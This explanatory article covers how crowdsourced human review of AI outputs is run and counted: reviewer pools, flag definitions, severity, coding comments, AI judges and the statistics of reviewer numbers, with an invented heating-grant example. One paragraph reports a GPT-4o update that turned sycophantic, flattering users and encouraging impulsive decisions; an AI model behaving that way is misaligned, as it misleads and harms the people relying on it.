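# Crowdsourced human review of AI outputs: counting flags, handling disagreement and allowing for reviewer expertise

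## What crowdsourced review of AI outputs is

In crowdsourced human review, a developer or researcher judges an AI model by giving some of its outputs to a large pool of people, asking them to mark what is wrong, and reporting the share of outputs they marked. An output can be an answer, a conversation, a change to a program's code, or a record of the actions an AI agent took. Developers use human reviewers because much of what models write has no answer key. A computer can check a sum or run a program's tests, but it has no reference answer for whether a news summary misleads its readers.

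Crowdsourced review produces a percentage that depends partly on the model and partly on who the reviewers were, what they counted as wrong, how many of them saw each output and how the team combined their answers. Two careful teams could therefore report quite different figures for the same model, although readers tend to take the figure as a fact about the model alone.

### How a review runs

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, describes a review in which journalists at 22 broadcasters evaluated answers from AI assistants. The organisers chose 30 questions from what audiences had searched for, such as who the Pope is and how Donald Trump calculated his tariffs. Each broadcaster put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The Finnish broadcaster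 did so in two languages, which made 23 sets of 120 answers, or 2,760. The organisers dropped refusals, failed attempts and answers that no journalist was free to evaluate, which left 2,709.

A pool of 271 journalists then read the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context and a few other criteria, choosing between "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" and "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. A rating of "significant issues" is one example of a flag, a reviewer's recorded judgement that an output has a fault of a defined kind. The journalists also described what was wrong in free-text comments. One answer can receive several flags. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio sketch as fact, altered a quotation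 from it, and linked to a newspaper video that contained none of the information. The reviewer wrote "zero context, nothing" about the missing background.

Project teams at each broadcaster checked whether the evidence supported every significant issue that journalists had flagged. Because the teams started from these flags, they could remove mistaken ones more easily than they could find faults the journalists had missed.

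The EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. The figure rose to 81% when "some issues" were included. These flag rates are hard to interpret without knowing their unit and counting rule. Here the unit is the output rather than the single review, and an answer counts towards the 45% if it has a significant issue on any criterion. The 45% is an average across four assistants. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three. The 45% is based on the 2,709 answers to shared questions. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), gives a total of more than 3,000 responses because it includes answers to extra local questions.

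### Who the reviewers are

Journalists are expensive to use as reviewers. The easiest pool to enlarge is paid workers, whom researchers recruit through websites such as Prolific for tasks that need care but no special training. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), workers received £6 for a batch of 20 dialogues that took about 40 minutes, or 30p a dialogue. Three workers judged each item, and the researchers added more when the three disagreed. Workers had to pass a quiz on the definitions to take part. The researchers also hid tests among the real items, using answers that experts had verified, and excluded anyone who agreed with the experts on fewer than 30% of the tests.

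Crowd workers don't represent the public well. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which used Prolific workers in place of students revising for an exam, notes that many of them have experience annotating for AI projects and a financial reason to read attentively. A real student may read faster and notice less. A crowd's flag rate is therefore a doubtful guide to how often ordinary users would spot the same faults.

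Panels of professionals are useful when a layperson could not see the fault, as with the journalists above or the clinicians who have reviewed ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. A company's own staff can try a model before anyone else has it, and they know how the company wants it to behave. OpenAI has its staff experts spend time with each new model before launch, which it informally calls "vibe checks".

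Users and volunteers cost almost nothing and ask their own questions. ChatGPT's users leave thumbs up and thumbs down, and visitors to the public website LMArena compare models for free. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) describes one release of LMArena's data, which has 135,634 votes on 53 models from a little over three months of 2025, with prompts in well over a hundred languages. No paid panel has nearly as much variety. However, the organisers' data do not identify the voters, and one person may have voted many times, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes. An analyst therefore cannot check whether a particular voter was careful.

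Different pools of reviewers can disagree about the same model. In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Some of the staff testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, while the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and released the update on 25 April, but began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI calls the release the wrong decision and concedes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This is only modest evidence that staff make better reviewers, because nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and the testers reported something closer to unease about tone.

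### Flags, votes and ratings

Visitors to LMArena compare answers instead of flagging faults. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and says which is better, that they tie, or that both are unsatisfactory. If both answers contain an invented fact, the visitor can still prefer one, which raises that model's rating without recording the fault. The website calculates ratings from the votes on a scale like the one used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one that voters prefer the higher-rated model. The ratings don't measure how often a model makes errors, and the ranking might not change even if every model halved its errors.

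The option "both unsatisfactory" is the closest to a flag, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* excludes those votes from its analysis. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues more broadly that preference votes reward answers that seem helpful and only weakly constrain factual correctness, honesty and safety. That is a fair objection to treating a leaderboard as a safety test, but it matters less if the purpose is to find out which model people would rather use.

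Reviewers can also score each output on a scale. All these forms are common. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people assessed long machine-written texts. They found yes-or-no judgements in 26% of the papers and comparisons of two texts in 22%. Agree-disagree scales and numeric scales each appeared in about as many papers.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from James Evans's group at the University of Chicago, describes a very large recent exercise that used ratings. The researchers collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed and the background to it, and 26 language models proposed hypotheses from that material alone.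 The researchers then asked 112,101 scientists to rate five of the AI hypotheses about the puzzle in their own paper. Each scientist scored the hypotheses from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how willing they would be to adopt the idea. Of the scientists contacted, 6,749 took part. Many dropped out at a test of whether they understood the criteria, and the researchers discarded careless responses, which left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people.

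Only about 6% of those invited took part, so they may have been unusual. Bao and colleagues found no difference between them and those who did not respond in age, publications, citations or earlier use of AI, but people with strong feelings about AI may still have been more likely to answer. The reviewers knew the puzzles in their own papers better than anyone, but they favoured ideas that resembled their own.

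The study has one result that bears directly on review by mixed pools. More senior scientists, by citations, were less willing to adopt the AI's ideas. The gap between the least and the most cited in a field was about 0.16 points on the nine-point scale once the researchers had allowed for rated quality, and seniority had no clear effect on the ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability. Whether seniority showed up at all depended on which question the scientists were answering. (The claim in the paper's title rests on automatic analysis of the texts and not on these ratings.)

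An AI judge is a language model that reviews outputs in place of a person or alongside one. It can flag, vote or rate, and it is cheap enough to use in bulk. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) uses one set of 57,477 votes by people on 64 models and a companion set of 49,938 comparisons by an AI judge. An AI judge's verdicts have no authority of their own, so somebody has to check them against people's. Bao and colleagues had three models from 2025 rate ideas on the same scales as the scientists. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any scale, where 1 would be perfect correspondence and 0 none. These low correlations are hard to interpret because almost every idea had a single human rater, so we can't tell how closely two scientists would have matched each other.

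### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or parallel reviews give the same result. Bao and colleagues could not measure it among their own raters, so they used peer reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 academic conferences as a substitute. When one reviewer had scored one paper above another, a second reviewer agreed about the order 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The comparison is rough because the two papers in a pair usually had different reviewers with different scoring habits, and Bao and colleagues treat 61% as a lower bound. Even so, it is low for trained people judging work in their own field.

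Reliability also includes whether the same person rates consistently on different days. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) tested this by having participants rate seven ideas in each wave of a survey, six from an AI and one written by a person. The same human idea appeared in every wave, in the same format as the others, so any change in its scores had to come from the raters.

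Validity is how far a result supports the conclusion drawn from it, and agreement among reviewers does not guarantee it. The engineer Spurthi Tallam, writing in the Hindustan Times, imagines a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are right, while another flags it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. If the organisers then told everyone to check only the eligibility rules, reviewers would agree far more often, but the flag rate would not measure whether the answers help citizens get their money.

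Published research often gives readers no way to judge either quality. Mei and colleagues examined 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Of these, 46% reported how far their reviewers agreed, as did 51% of those that mentioned having more than one reviewer. Around 30% described how they had settled disagreements, most often by majority vote. The studies were typically small, with a median of three reviewers and 170 outputs, and no research team had calculated in advance how many outputs it would need. Among the papers that described their reviewers, half used domain experts, 31% used students, and 13% had their own authors do some of the reviewing.

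Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of an item, so these shares probably make the field's reporting look better than it is. Their own reading was also imperfect. In a trial on five papers, their coders matched the lead authors on 81% of the yes-or-no questions. A missing agreement figure does not show that the reviewers disagreed, because a team that discusses every case until it reaches consensus may have no meaningful figure to report. But without one, a reader cannot tell that team from one whose reviewers were close to guessing.

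### Sensitivity, specificity and an invented example

Sensitivity and specificity together measure how well a reviewer finds faults, which agreement between reviewers does not show. Sensitivity is the chance that a reviewer flags an output that has the fault, and specificity is the chance that a reviewer does not flag an output without it. Both are necessary because a person who flags everything has perfect sensitivity but a specificity of zero.

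A review usually aims to find the true fault rate, the share of outputs that have the fault whether or not anyone flags it. In a real review, nobody knows this rate beforehand. In an invented case, the rate is set from the start, so reviewers' reports can be compared with the actual faults.

As a made-up example, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of which have a serious fault. Five people, some junior and some senior, review each answer, which makes 5,000 reviews. A junior reviewer has a 50% chance of flagging a faulty answer and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a sound one. For a senior reviewer, the chances are 80% and 2%.

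| Invented reviewers | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Senior | 0.80 | 0.98 |

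## Deciding what counts as a flag and coding the comments

In the invented example, 100 of the 1,000 answers have a serious fault. A real team has to decide what a serious fault is before it can count any. It also has to decide how reviewers grade a fault, whether they pick from a list or write freely, what they do when they can't tell, and how much text one flag covers. After the review, somebody has to turn the comments into something the team can count.

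### Defining the fault

Suppose the invented model answers questions about public services, and someone asks how to get a home heating grant. The model writes: "You qualify if you are over 65 and your household income is below £20,000. Fill in the form on the council's website and attach proof of income." All of this is correct, but the answer leaves out the 31 March application deadline.

Two teams agree on every fact about the grant but define a flag differently. One uses an accuracy definition, under which reviewers flag an answer that states something false, so they pass this one. The other uses a harm definition, under which reviewers flag an answer if someone who relied on it could lose money they are entitled to. They flag this one because a person who trusted it might apply in April.

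The accuracy definition is easier to apply and suits a team that wants to know how often a model makes things up. The harm definition is closer to what a council would worry about. But every answer leaves something out, so reviewers using the harm definition need a list of what a complete answer must contain. From here on, a serious fault in the invented example is one that meets the harm definition.

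The exact instructions can matter as much as the general idea. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) studied how twelve models fail at maths word problems in eleven languages. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, checked the solutions for a failure called compositional collapse, in which a model identifies a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. Native speakers, one for each language, judged 179 of the solutions. They agreed with the AI judge 97.8% of the time on whether the final answer was right, but in only 50.7% of 142 cases on whether a failure was a collapse. Chance alone would have produced 45.7% agreement on the second question.

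People could apply the category, though. A second group of native speakers rated the same 142 failures without seeing the earlier labels, and the two groups agreed on 83.5% of the 121 that both were willing to classify. The trouble lay in the AI judge's instructions, which covered parts of a problem that a model had "noticed or invented". The people's instructions covered only parts it had noticed and included a worked example. When Beesetty gave the same AI judge the people's instructions, it agreed with the second group on 82.1% of the cases that it classified. The judge called 66% of the failures collapses under the old instructions and 44% of those it classified under the new ones. Beesetty changed several things at once, so the wording of the definition may not explain the whole difference.

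Instructions also have to settle borderline cases. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 45 crowd workers mark errors in 1,200 short texts that models had written from weather, phone and football data. They told the workers to accept rounded temperatures and to ignore opinions, such as calling a phone lightweight. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had 124 crowd workers check 496 short hotel blurbs against longer descriptions. They treated phrases like "a local gem" as ordinary advertising, not unsupported claims. Counting such phrases as errors would have produced a much higher error count for the same blurbs.

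### Severity

In the broadcasters' study of news answers, including the lesser issues nearly doubled the flag rate. A severity cut-off can also change which outputs look worst. In *JuICE* (2026), from KAIST, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada, 44 native speakers from four countries marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 AI-written stories, ideas and pieces of advice, and rated the importance of each error as high, medium or low. On average, they marked more errors per response in American English than in Korean (2.44 against 1.93), but fewer errors of high importance (0.31 against 0.48).

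Ratings like "high" and "low" mean little unless the team ties them to consequences. Schmidtová and colleagues assessed the likely consequences of 60 of the errors that workers had marked in the hotel blurbs. They judged that 32 were not errors, 13 were unlikely to make a guest complain, 13 might bring a complaint but no demand for money, and 2 were likely to lead to a claim for compensation or seriously damage the company's reputation. For the heating grant, "high" could mean that an applicant might lose the money, "medium" that they would have to make further enquiries, and "low" that the answer would only annoy them.

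Reviewers seem to agree less about severity than about whether a fault exists. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Coding these criticisms raises the same problems as coding comments on a model's answers. The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance on three levels, and if it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

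For 27 of the papers, two scientists did this independently. They agreed on correctness for 85.8% of the criticisms but on significance for only 59.9%. Significance had three options and correctness only two, which left more room for disagreement, and two common corrections for chance lead to conflicting conclusions about whether significance was harder to judge. Kim and colleagues' order of questions is still worth copying because it stops people from grading the severity of a fault that isn't there. Any figure for severity then covers only the comments that were judged correct.

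### Fixed categories or free comments

Kasner and colleagues gave their workers six categories: contradictory, not checkable, misleading, incoherent, repetitive and other. "Misleading" included statements that are technically true but leave out something important, so the heating-grant answer would belong there. A fixed list makes counting quick, but reviewers often choose the wrong item. When the researchers rechecked 108 of the workers' marks, they found 49 correct and 4 partly correct. In another 17, about one in six of the total, the workers had found an error but chosen the wrong category. A further 31 marks were mistaken, and the researchers couldn't decide about the remaining 7.

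A fault can also fit several categories. In Beesetty's study, half of the 1,546 failures had evidence for more than one category, but the program gave each failure a single label by testing the categories in order and stopping at the first match. Collapse made up between 26% and 76% of the failures, depending on the order. A team can avoid this problem by allowing several labels and reporting the share of outputs with each one. These shares may add up to more than the share of outputs with any error. Among the hotel blurbs, 42% had an error, while the three types of error appeared in 20%, 19% and 7%.

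Free comments are slower to process, but they can record things that the designers of a form did not expect. The Chinese and Bengali translations of one of Beesetty's maths problems left out the words saying that one man's puppies had spots, so the official answer no longer fitted the question. Beesetty had already found this mistake when a reviewer who knew nothing about it wrote that the model had treated 702 puppies as unspotted "because spots were not mentioned", an explanation that a yes-or-no label could not have recorded.

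*JuICE* combined both approaches. Its native speakers labelled each error either "cultural" or "linguistic" and then explained it in their own words. The researchers later sorted the explanations into eight narrower categories, with a model doing most of the sorting from examples they had sorted by hand. In a check of 191 errors, the model's agreement with people was only moderate, but about as good as people's agreement with each other. Combining the approaches is probably best for a new kind of review, because a team that keeps the explanations can sort them again if its categories turn out to be poor.

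### Letting reviewers say "cannot judge"

A reviewer who is unsure and has no way to say so has to guess, and the instructions can influence the guess either way. Kasner and colleagues told workers to skip anything they were not sure about, so an unmarked passage could be one they judged correct or one they doubted. The opposite seems to have happened with the hotel blurbs, where Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a detail as an error when they could not quickly find it in a long description. The results would then count the workers' difficulty in checking a claim as a fault in the text.

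Reviewers may not use an "unsure" option even when they have one. Beesetty's first group of native speakers never used the "not sure" option in 179 judgements, while the second group answered "unclear" in 21 of 142. Beesetty couldn't tell whether the people or the instructions caused the difference. A short trial before the main review would at least show whether anyone uses the option.

The team then has to decide how to count "cannot judge" answers. Suppose in 100 reviews, 20 people flag a fault, 70 do not and 10 cannot judge. The flag rate is 20% of all reviews but 22% of the reviews with a verdict. If all ten undecided reviewers had been looking at real faults, the rate should have been 30%. The simplest solution is to report the ten separately.

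### Passage, output or conversation

A flag on a passage shows a developer where the problem is, but people seldom mark the same words. Researchers measure the overlap with a score that runs from 0, when two people's marks share no text, to 1, when the marks are identical. Schmidtová and colleagues had two workers mark each hotel blurb, and the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.34. It fell to between 0.11 and 0.20 when marks counted as matching only if they also named the same type of error. Carelessness explains some of the disagreement, since only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. But when seven members of Kasner's team marked the same 12 texts, using categories and guidelines the team had written, their average overlap was only 0.44.

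Two people can mark different sentences and still agree that an answer is faulty, so low overlap between the marked passages does not necessarily mean that a flag rate for whole outputs is unreliable. Flags on whole outputs also work better for omissions, which leave no words to mark. Kasner and colleagues advise against relying on marked passages alone to find omissions. The *JuICE* team had a category for missing cultural context and attached each case to the nearest relevant words. For example, when a response listed Indonesia's minority religions without Catholicism or Confucianism, the mark went on the list. Reviewers of the heating-grant answer could mark "Fill in the form" for the missing deadline, but some would probably mark other words.

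Some faults are visible only in a whole conversation. For example, a user might mention being 62, and several messages later the model might explain how to apply for the heating grant. A reviewer who saw only the explanation would pass it because it is accurate, but this user is too young to qualify. Reading the whole conversation can also show that an omission was later corrected, as when an answer leaves out the deadline but the model gives the right date once the user asks.

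Flag rates for conversations also depend on their length. If each answer independently had a 10% chance of a fault, 65% of ten-answer conversations would contain at least one. A team could make its model look much worse just by choosing longer conversations.

### Coding the comments

Coding turns free comments into records that a team can count. Suppose the same five reviewers, A to E, read ten of the invented model's answers and are asked to point out anything wrong. They write six comments, four of them on answer 1, the one about the heating grant. Reviewer A writes, "Never says when applications close, and there's no link to the form." B writes, "No closing date." C writes, "Deadline missing, link missing." D writes, "Clear and polite." A also comments that answer 2 gives too low an income limit and that answer 3 promises instalments when the council makes a single payment.

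The coder starts by splitting each comment into single claims, so that A's first comment becomes one claim about the deadline and another about the link. Kim and colleagues split peer reviews by hand, using bullet points and words like "First" and "Second" as guides. Na and Kim (2026), in *ReviewMap*, had a program split reviews of 500 conference papers at list markers and paragraph breaks. The program produced 17,654 comments, but they acknowledge that some were only fragments.

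Next, the coder merges claims that describe the same fault in the same output, even if the wording differs, as with "No closing date" and "Deadline missing". *JuICE* used a model to compare the explanations for overlapping marks and decide whether they described the same problem. Two marks on the same words stayed separate if the reviewers had different objections. The researchers checked 50 of these decisions by hand and found no mistakes.

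The coder then gives each claim a category and a severity. The original claims should stay in the table, each with its reviewer and output, because the team can't tell from the merged list alone how many people noticed each fault.

| Answer | Reviewer | Invented claim | Category | Severity | Merged fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | No deadline | Omission | High | Deadline |
| 1 | A | No link to form | Omission | Low | Link |
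| 1 | B | No deadline | Omission | High | Deadline |
| 1 | C | No deadline | Omission | High | Deadline |
| 1 | C | No link to form | Omission | Low | Link |
| 2 | A | Income limit too low | False statement | High | Income limit |
| 3 | A | Payment in instalments | False statement | Medium | Payment |

The seven claims describe four faults. The team can also use this table to try out different definitions without asking the reviewers to start again. The accuracy definition applies to answers 2 and 3, which contain false statements. The harm definition applies to answers 1 and 2, because someone could miss the deadline or wrongly conclude that they earn too much to apply. Both definitions give a flag rate of 2 in 10 outputs, but only answer 2 meets both.

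A second person should code a sample without seeing the first person's codes. Na and Kim had five people label 470 peer-review comments as assessing a paper's claims and methods, judging the value of its contribution, or doing neither. Pairs of labellers agreed 88.1% of the time on average, and all five agreed on 352 comments, but agreement was modest after allowing for chance. Value judgement was the most common label for only 51 comments, so people could agree often without being good at recognising value judgements. A sample used to check a rare category therefore needs enough examples of it.

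### Checking whether the comments are right

Two coders can agree about what a comment means even if the reviewer who wrote it was mistaken, so somebody also has to compare the comment with the output. In the second stage of *JuICE*, each native speaker decided whether to keep the errors that the other had marked in the same response. They accepted between 64% and 87%, depending on the country and language. Checks of crowd workers' marks have had worse results. Kasner and colleagues found that about 45% of the marks in their sample were fully correct, and when experts examined 60 marks on the hotel blurbs, slightly over half were not errors.

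These percentages depend on how strict the check was. Kim and colleagues told their scientists to reject a criticism if they had even slight doubts about any part of it, while the *JuICE* team asked one native speaker to confirm or reject another's judgement. A check can also confirm some kinds of fault more often than others. In *JuICE*, acceptance was lowest for American English, where 70% of the errors were matters of interpretation such as tone or symbolism, and highest for Bengali, where 36% were. Requiring a second person to agree probably removes a larger share of the subtle faults than of the obvious ones, including some subtle faults that are real.

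In every country and language, the native speakers accepted more of the errors marked by two AI judges (84% to 93%) than of those marked by each other. The AI judges tended to mark errors that are easier to verify, like wrong facts and bad grammar. They are still not a substitute for people, since none of the ten models the researchers later tested as judges found more than 48% of the errors that people had marked.

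Recognising a fault that someone else has pointed out is much easier than finding it unaided. Kim and colleagues estimate that a second human reviewer independently raised only about 26% of the criticisms made by the first. Yet the scientists judged 92% of criticisms correct for the human reviewer they rated best on each paper and 79% for the one they rated worst, so most of the criticisms that only one person made must have been sound. A team that discarded every unmatched comment would miss many real faults, so it is better to have someone check them.

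### Counting comments, reviewers and outputs

The six invented comments give very different totals depending on what the team counts. A review here means one person reading one output, so there are 50 reviews. An output counts as flagged if any reviewer flagged it.

| Unit | With any fault | With a missing deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 5 of 6 (83%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Reviewers | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
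| Reviews | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Outputs | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |

If a model left out the deadline once in ten answers, a report that "half of all comments mentioned a missing deadline" could be true but misleading. Comments are a particularly bad basis for a flag rate because people tend to write them when something is wrong. Counting comments also gives the most weight to whoever writes the most. Reviewer A wrote half of the comments here, and without A only one answer would have a flag.

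The gap can be equally large in real data. Na and Kim had three AI models label all 17,654 of their peer-review comments. Value judgements made up 17% of the comments, but 83% of the reviews contained at least one. Both figures may be too high, because in a test on 470 comments the models found 75 value judgements and people found 51.

The choice of unit can even change who scores higher. The human peer reviews in Kim and colleagues' study contained anywhere from 1 to 72 criticisms, while the AI reviewers could make no more than five. The researchers calculated the percentage of correct criticisms for each paper and averaged those percentages, rather than pooling all the criticisms, which would have let a few very long reviews dominate the result. This way, the human reviewer whom scientists rated worst on each paper was correct 79.1% of the time, compared with 83.7% for Claude Opus 4.5.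 With all the criticisms pooled, the order reverses, with 86.0% for the human reviewers and 84.6% for Claude. Neither order is secure, because the difference in the averages by paper was small enough to be due to chance.

Pooling did not improve the worst-rated humans' results on every measure. The share of their criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported fell from 36.2% when averaged by paper to 29.3% when pooled. The longest reviews evidently contained many correct but minor points. The average by paper better indicates what an author can expect from a typical review, while the pooled figure describes a criticism picked at random from the full set.

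## Choosing reviewers, assigning outputs and designing the review screen

The team in the invented example still has to decide how many people will do its 5,000 reviews. Twenty reviewers could read 250 answers each, or 100 reviewers could read 50 each. The two plans cost about the same, but 100 reviewers give a much more precise flag rate. Which reviewers get which answers also matters, and the design of the review screen can raise or lower the flag rate even when the model stays the same.

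### How many outputs and how many reviewers

If a team repeated its review from scratch, it would get a slightly different flag rate. The model's next 1,000 answers might contain more faults, and a new group of reviewers might be stricter. Single reviews also vary for reasons of their own, as when a tired reviewer passes an answer that they would normally flag. All of this variation averages out, but over different numbers of things:

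> variance of the flag rate = (output variance ÷ number of outputs) + (reviewer variance ÷ number of reviewers) + (residual variance ÷ number of reviews)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far one exercise's flag rate typically falls from the average over many repetitions. The formula assumes that the team draws outputs and reviewers at random and divides the work equally among reviewers.

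Suppose one of 20 reviewers flags outputs 5 percentage points more often than the others do on average. She does a twentieth of the reviews, so she raises the overall rate by a quarter of a point. Adding reviewers would reduce her effect, but giving everyone twice as many answers would not, because she would still do a twentieth of the work.

To put numbers on this, suppose that all the invented reviewers are junior and that their personal flag rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. On average they flag half of the 100 faulty answers and 5% of the 900 sound ones, so 9.5% of reviews contain a flag. The variances are:

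- **Outputs:** a tenth of the answers have a 0.50 chance of a flag and the rest have a 0.05 chance, which gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.45² = 0.0182.
- **Reviewers:** 0.05² = 0.0025.
- **Residual:** a yes-or-no result that comes up 9.5% of the time has a total variance of 0.095 × 0.905 = 0.0860. Subtracting the other two leaves 0.0653.

With 20 reviewers, the variance of the flag rate is 0.0182/1,000 + 0.0025/20 + 0.0653/5,000 = 0.000156, so the standard error is 1.25 percentage points. Differences between reviewers account for 80% of that variance. With 100 reviewers, the standard error falls to 0.75 points.

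An analyst who wrongly treated all 5,000 reviews as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.41 points in either case. With 20 reviewers, they would report a 95% range of about 8.7% to 10.3%, when the correct range is about 7% to 12%.

| Invented reviewers | Outputs | Reviewers per output | Reviews | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 1.19 |
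| 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 250 | 20 | 5,000 | 1.05 |

Collecting twice as many answers from the same reviewers doubles the cost and barely improves the result. The table also shows that, for a fixed number of reviews, the overall rate is most precise when one person reads each output. But then the team can't see where reviewers disagree, and no second reviewer can catch what the first one missed.

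A team can estimate the spread between reviewers from a pilot, but the raw spread will be too large because some people will happen to draw more faulty answers than others. If each invented reviewer read 50 answers, their flag rates would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points instead of 5. The reviewer term matters only if the reviewers stand in for a larger pool. A company that only wants to know what its own 20 reviewers think can leave it out.

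After the review, an analyst can avoid the formula by resampling whole reviewers. *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026) uses this method to compare steps proposed by SynthEx, a system for planning chemical syntheses, with steps from the published literature. Ten raters scored the steps on four scales. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly drew ten raters at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and kept each rater's scores together. On every scale, at least one rater's comparison pointed in the opposite direction from the pooled result. Resampling individual scores would have hidden how much the result depended on which ten people rated the steps.

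A study of text-to-speech systems gives some idea of how many reviewers are enough. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) had 1,915 listeners compare seven systems in ten Indian languages, then recalculated the ranking with smaller crowds. Between 100 and 200 listeners were enough to nearly reproduce the full ranking. With 200 listeners, doing so took 500 to 1,000 sentences.

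These figures are probably too optimistic for estimating a flag rate. The researchers compared the small crowds with a full ranking that included the same people. The systems were also far apart, which made them easier to rank; the best won 70% of its comparisons and the worst 19%. Even after the ranking had settled, the scores stayed uncertain, and a flag rate is more like a score than a ranking.

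### Splitting a fixed budget

The usual practice in machine learning is to collect three to five ratings per item and take the most common answer. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, tested that habit. The researchers, from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, asked how best to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item. They took the pattern of people's answers from five sets of real ratings:

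| Dataset | Items | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 107,620 social media comments | 17,280 |
| DICES | 350 chatbot conversations, rated for safety | 123 |
| D3code | 4,554 items, rated for offensiveness | 4,309 in 21 countries |
| Jobs (two questions, counted as two sets) | 2,000 tweets about work | 5 per tweet |

A simulator then produced answers from an imaginary crowd and two imaginary models. Model A answered just as the crowd did, while model B's answers contained random noise. The researchers tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and up to 500 raters per item. For each combination, they checked whether a statistical test could detect that model A was better.

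The best balance between more items and more raters per item depended on the scoring method. If a model only had to match the crowd's most common answer, one or two raters per item usually worked best. For the Toxicity data, this took 2,500 ratings with one rater per comment. If a model had to match the full spread of opinion, such as a 60–40 split over whether a comment was toxic, the smallest budget that worked was 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per comment. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough under at least one scoring method, usually with more than ten raters per item.

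A thousand ratings with 120 raters per comment covers only about eight comments, and few developers would judge a model on so few outputs. The same study also calculated confidence intervals, or ranges of plausible values, for the gap between the models. When the models had to match the spread of opinion, those intervals were narrowest with one to ten raters per item, so the best number of raters depended heavily on which of the two statistical tools was used. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their recommendations by collecting new ratings.

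Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary on Google's research blog, that one, three or five raters per item are often not enough. This is good advice for a team studying the range of opinion, but their own results support using one or two raters for most majority-vote comparisons. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), a companion study of seven datasets, found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make results more repeatable on a fixed budget.

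Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google (2024) had earlier given the opposite advice for evaluating machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, they recommend one rater per item when the number of ratings is fixed, so that the study covers as many items as possible. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, who marked errors in the output of 13 to 15 translation systems. They then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and checked how often a second study reproduced the differences found in the first.

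The disagreement is mostly about purpose. Riley and colleagues wanted to rank systems by their average score, and averaging over many documents removed much of the noise. Two translators' rankings of the systems had a correlation of only 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese on a single document, but 0.69 and 0.85 across all the documents they shared. A flag rate is also an average, so it is closer to the translation case. A developer who mainly wants an overall rate should therefore spread the reviews over many outputs, while one who wants to know which answers divide people should collect more reviews of each output.

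Both approaches still need many different people. The 2025 simulations treated every rating as coming from a new person, but in real projects the same person rates many items and is strict or lenient on all of them. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, May 2026), resampled real ratings from DICES, Toxicity and D3code. In DICES, all 123 raters had judged all 350 conversations, so the researchers could either draw new raters for each conversation or keep the same raters throughout.

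Keeping the same raters made the models harder to tell apart. When 30% of model B's answers were noise, telling the models apart by majority-vote accuracy took 5,000 ratings under either method, although the evidence was weaker when the raters stayed the same. When 20% were noise, 25,000 ratings were enough if the simulation did not track who gave each rating, but even 50,000 were too few if it did. Anyone who ignored the raters' identities would therefore have reported a reliable result that the data could not support, the same mistake as reporting 0.41 points in the invented example.

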